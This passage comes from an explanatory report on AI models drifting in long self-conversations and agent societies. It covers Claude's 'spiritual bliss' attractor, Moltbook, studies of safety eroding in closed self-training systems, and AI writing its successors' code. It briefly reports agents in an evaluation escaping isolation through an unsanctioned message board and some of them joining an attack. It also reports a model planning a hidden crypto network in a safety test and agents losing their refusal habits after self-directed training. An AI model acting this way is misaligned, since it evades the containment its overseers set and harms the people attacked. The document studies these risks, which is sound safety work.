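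Anthropic calls this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it didn't train the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer brings up Alexander's explanation that the model is slightly inclined to be warm and agreeable, and that this inclination builds up as each copy responds to the other's warmth. This is the same explanation as for the copied pictures.

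*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* describes a test in which each of seven Claude models had 200 conversations with itself. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. The conditions were the same for every model, so the different topics probably come from differences in training, which the feedback loop then amplifies.

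Anthropic also let copies of Opus 4 end their conversations whenever they liked. The copies stopped after about seven turns, typically while they were still discussing philosophy and expressing gratitude, before they used emoji or fell silent. Moving away counts as niche construction in animals, and leaving early kept the copies in more ordinary conditions. They may just have had a habit of rounding off conversations, but the result shows that an agent with more control over its situation can end up with a smaller distribution shift.

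The model also drifted when it had a task, reaching the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated safety tests. In one test, Opus 4 began by planning a hidden online network for moving cryptocurrency and ended by writing mystical verse. Drift like this makes a model less useful for any task, including harmful ones, so it resembles a loss of competence more than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

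### Societies of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, opened in late January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents there seemed to form a society with rules, mutual aid and a religion within five days, but calls this an illusion of sociality. People run the agents and can tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that activity peaks during American and European business hours, which suggests that people prompt much of it.

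Some researchers see Moltbook as a warning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, stay cut off from the outside world and remain safe. Their argument starts from what the agents know about human standards of safety. If they learn only from text they have written themselves, they can't learn anything further about those standards:

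I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

Here π\* is the human standard, Θₜ is the state of all the agents after t rounds, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another.

Wang and colleagues then consider what the agents' text leaves out. If agents never ask each other for help with a crime, for example, their text won't contain refusals of such requests. The researchers assume that behaviour missing from the training text tends to fade, as rare phrases do in model collapse, so the agents would gradually lose the habit of refusing.

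This could well happen, but the formula doesn't make it inevitable. Under the formula, the information can't grow, but it could stay the same. A society could keep a copy of its original model and reject any later version that refused less often. This would need no outside information, and Wang and colleagues recommend regular checks against the original model. The claim that safety must decline therefore depends on the assumption about fading, and on the agents doing nothing to prevent it.

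Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One retrained its agents after each round, and the other stored summaries of their conversations. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and worse at picking true answers. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. But they didn't run a system with outside information for comparison. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even though they weren't closed off, so isolation may not have been the cause.

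Their evidence from Moltbook consists of striking examples, such as a religion called Crustafarianism and a bot that kept repeating the same compliment. These examples can't show a trend, and Moltbook isn't a closed society, because people instruct its agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for trends and found little sign that agents converged. The average content of the site stabilized quickly, but individual agents remained diverse, no agent kept its influence for long, and no stable consensus formed. The study attributes this to the lack of a shared memory, so agents that had one might behave differently.

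According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated in an OpenAI evaluation had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack.

### Work that shapes later models

An agent's work can also affect how developers, or the agent itself, train the next model. Any change is then stored in the weights, so deleting a memory won't reverse it. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All of these models became less safe, and in a run of 200 training steps the decline was gradual. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

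Shao and colleagues found a clearer change in a computer-use agent that chooses its own training tasks based on its recent failures. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Avoiding fraudulent sites depends partly on skill at spotting them, but the agent seems to have lost its disposition to refuse harmful instructions that it understands.

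These tests compare models before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of self-made tasks from that of training in general. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already found that further training can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it to. A better comparison would train one copy of a model on tasks it made itself and another copy on the same number of tasks written by people.

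Brach and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Moltbook. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from the site, and separately on the same number of posts from Reddit, a discussion site for people. Before this training, the model picked the true answer to 36.6% of questions in a test that includes common misconceptions. The table shows its scores after training at three strengths.

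| Training text | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

In this model, training on social media posts seems to reduce truthfulness whether the posts were written by AI agents or, as in the Reddit column, by people. Brach and colleagues also had another AI model score how well the answers fitted human values. They report a decline with both kinds of text, but the scores are erratic. After heavy training on Moltbook, the average was 92.5 out of 100, almost the same as the original 93.1.

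Moltbook posts could still reach future models in large numbers. In their posts, the agents link to Moltbook more than to any other site, so a program that gathers training text by following links may keep returning there. But developers choose whether to include the posts in a training set.

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

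Neither figure is evidence that any model's dispositions have changed. Both are percentages of all code, so they give every line equal weight, even though a few lines that decide which answers earn a reward could greatly affect how the next model behaves and code for a website has no effect on it. To find out whether Claude's work changes its successors, Anthropic could train pairs of small models that differ only in whether people or Claude designed the training, then give both the same safety tests.
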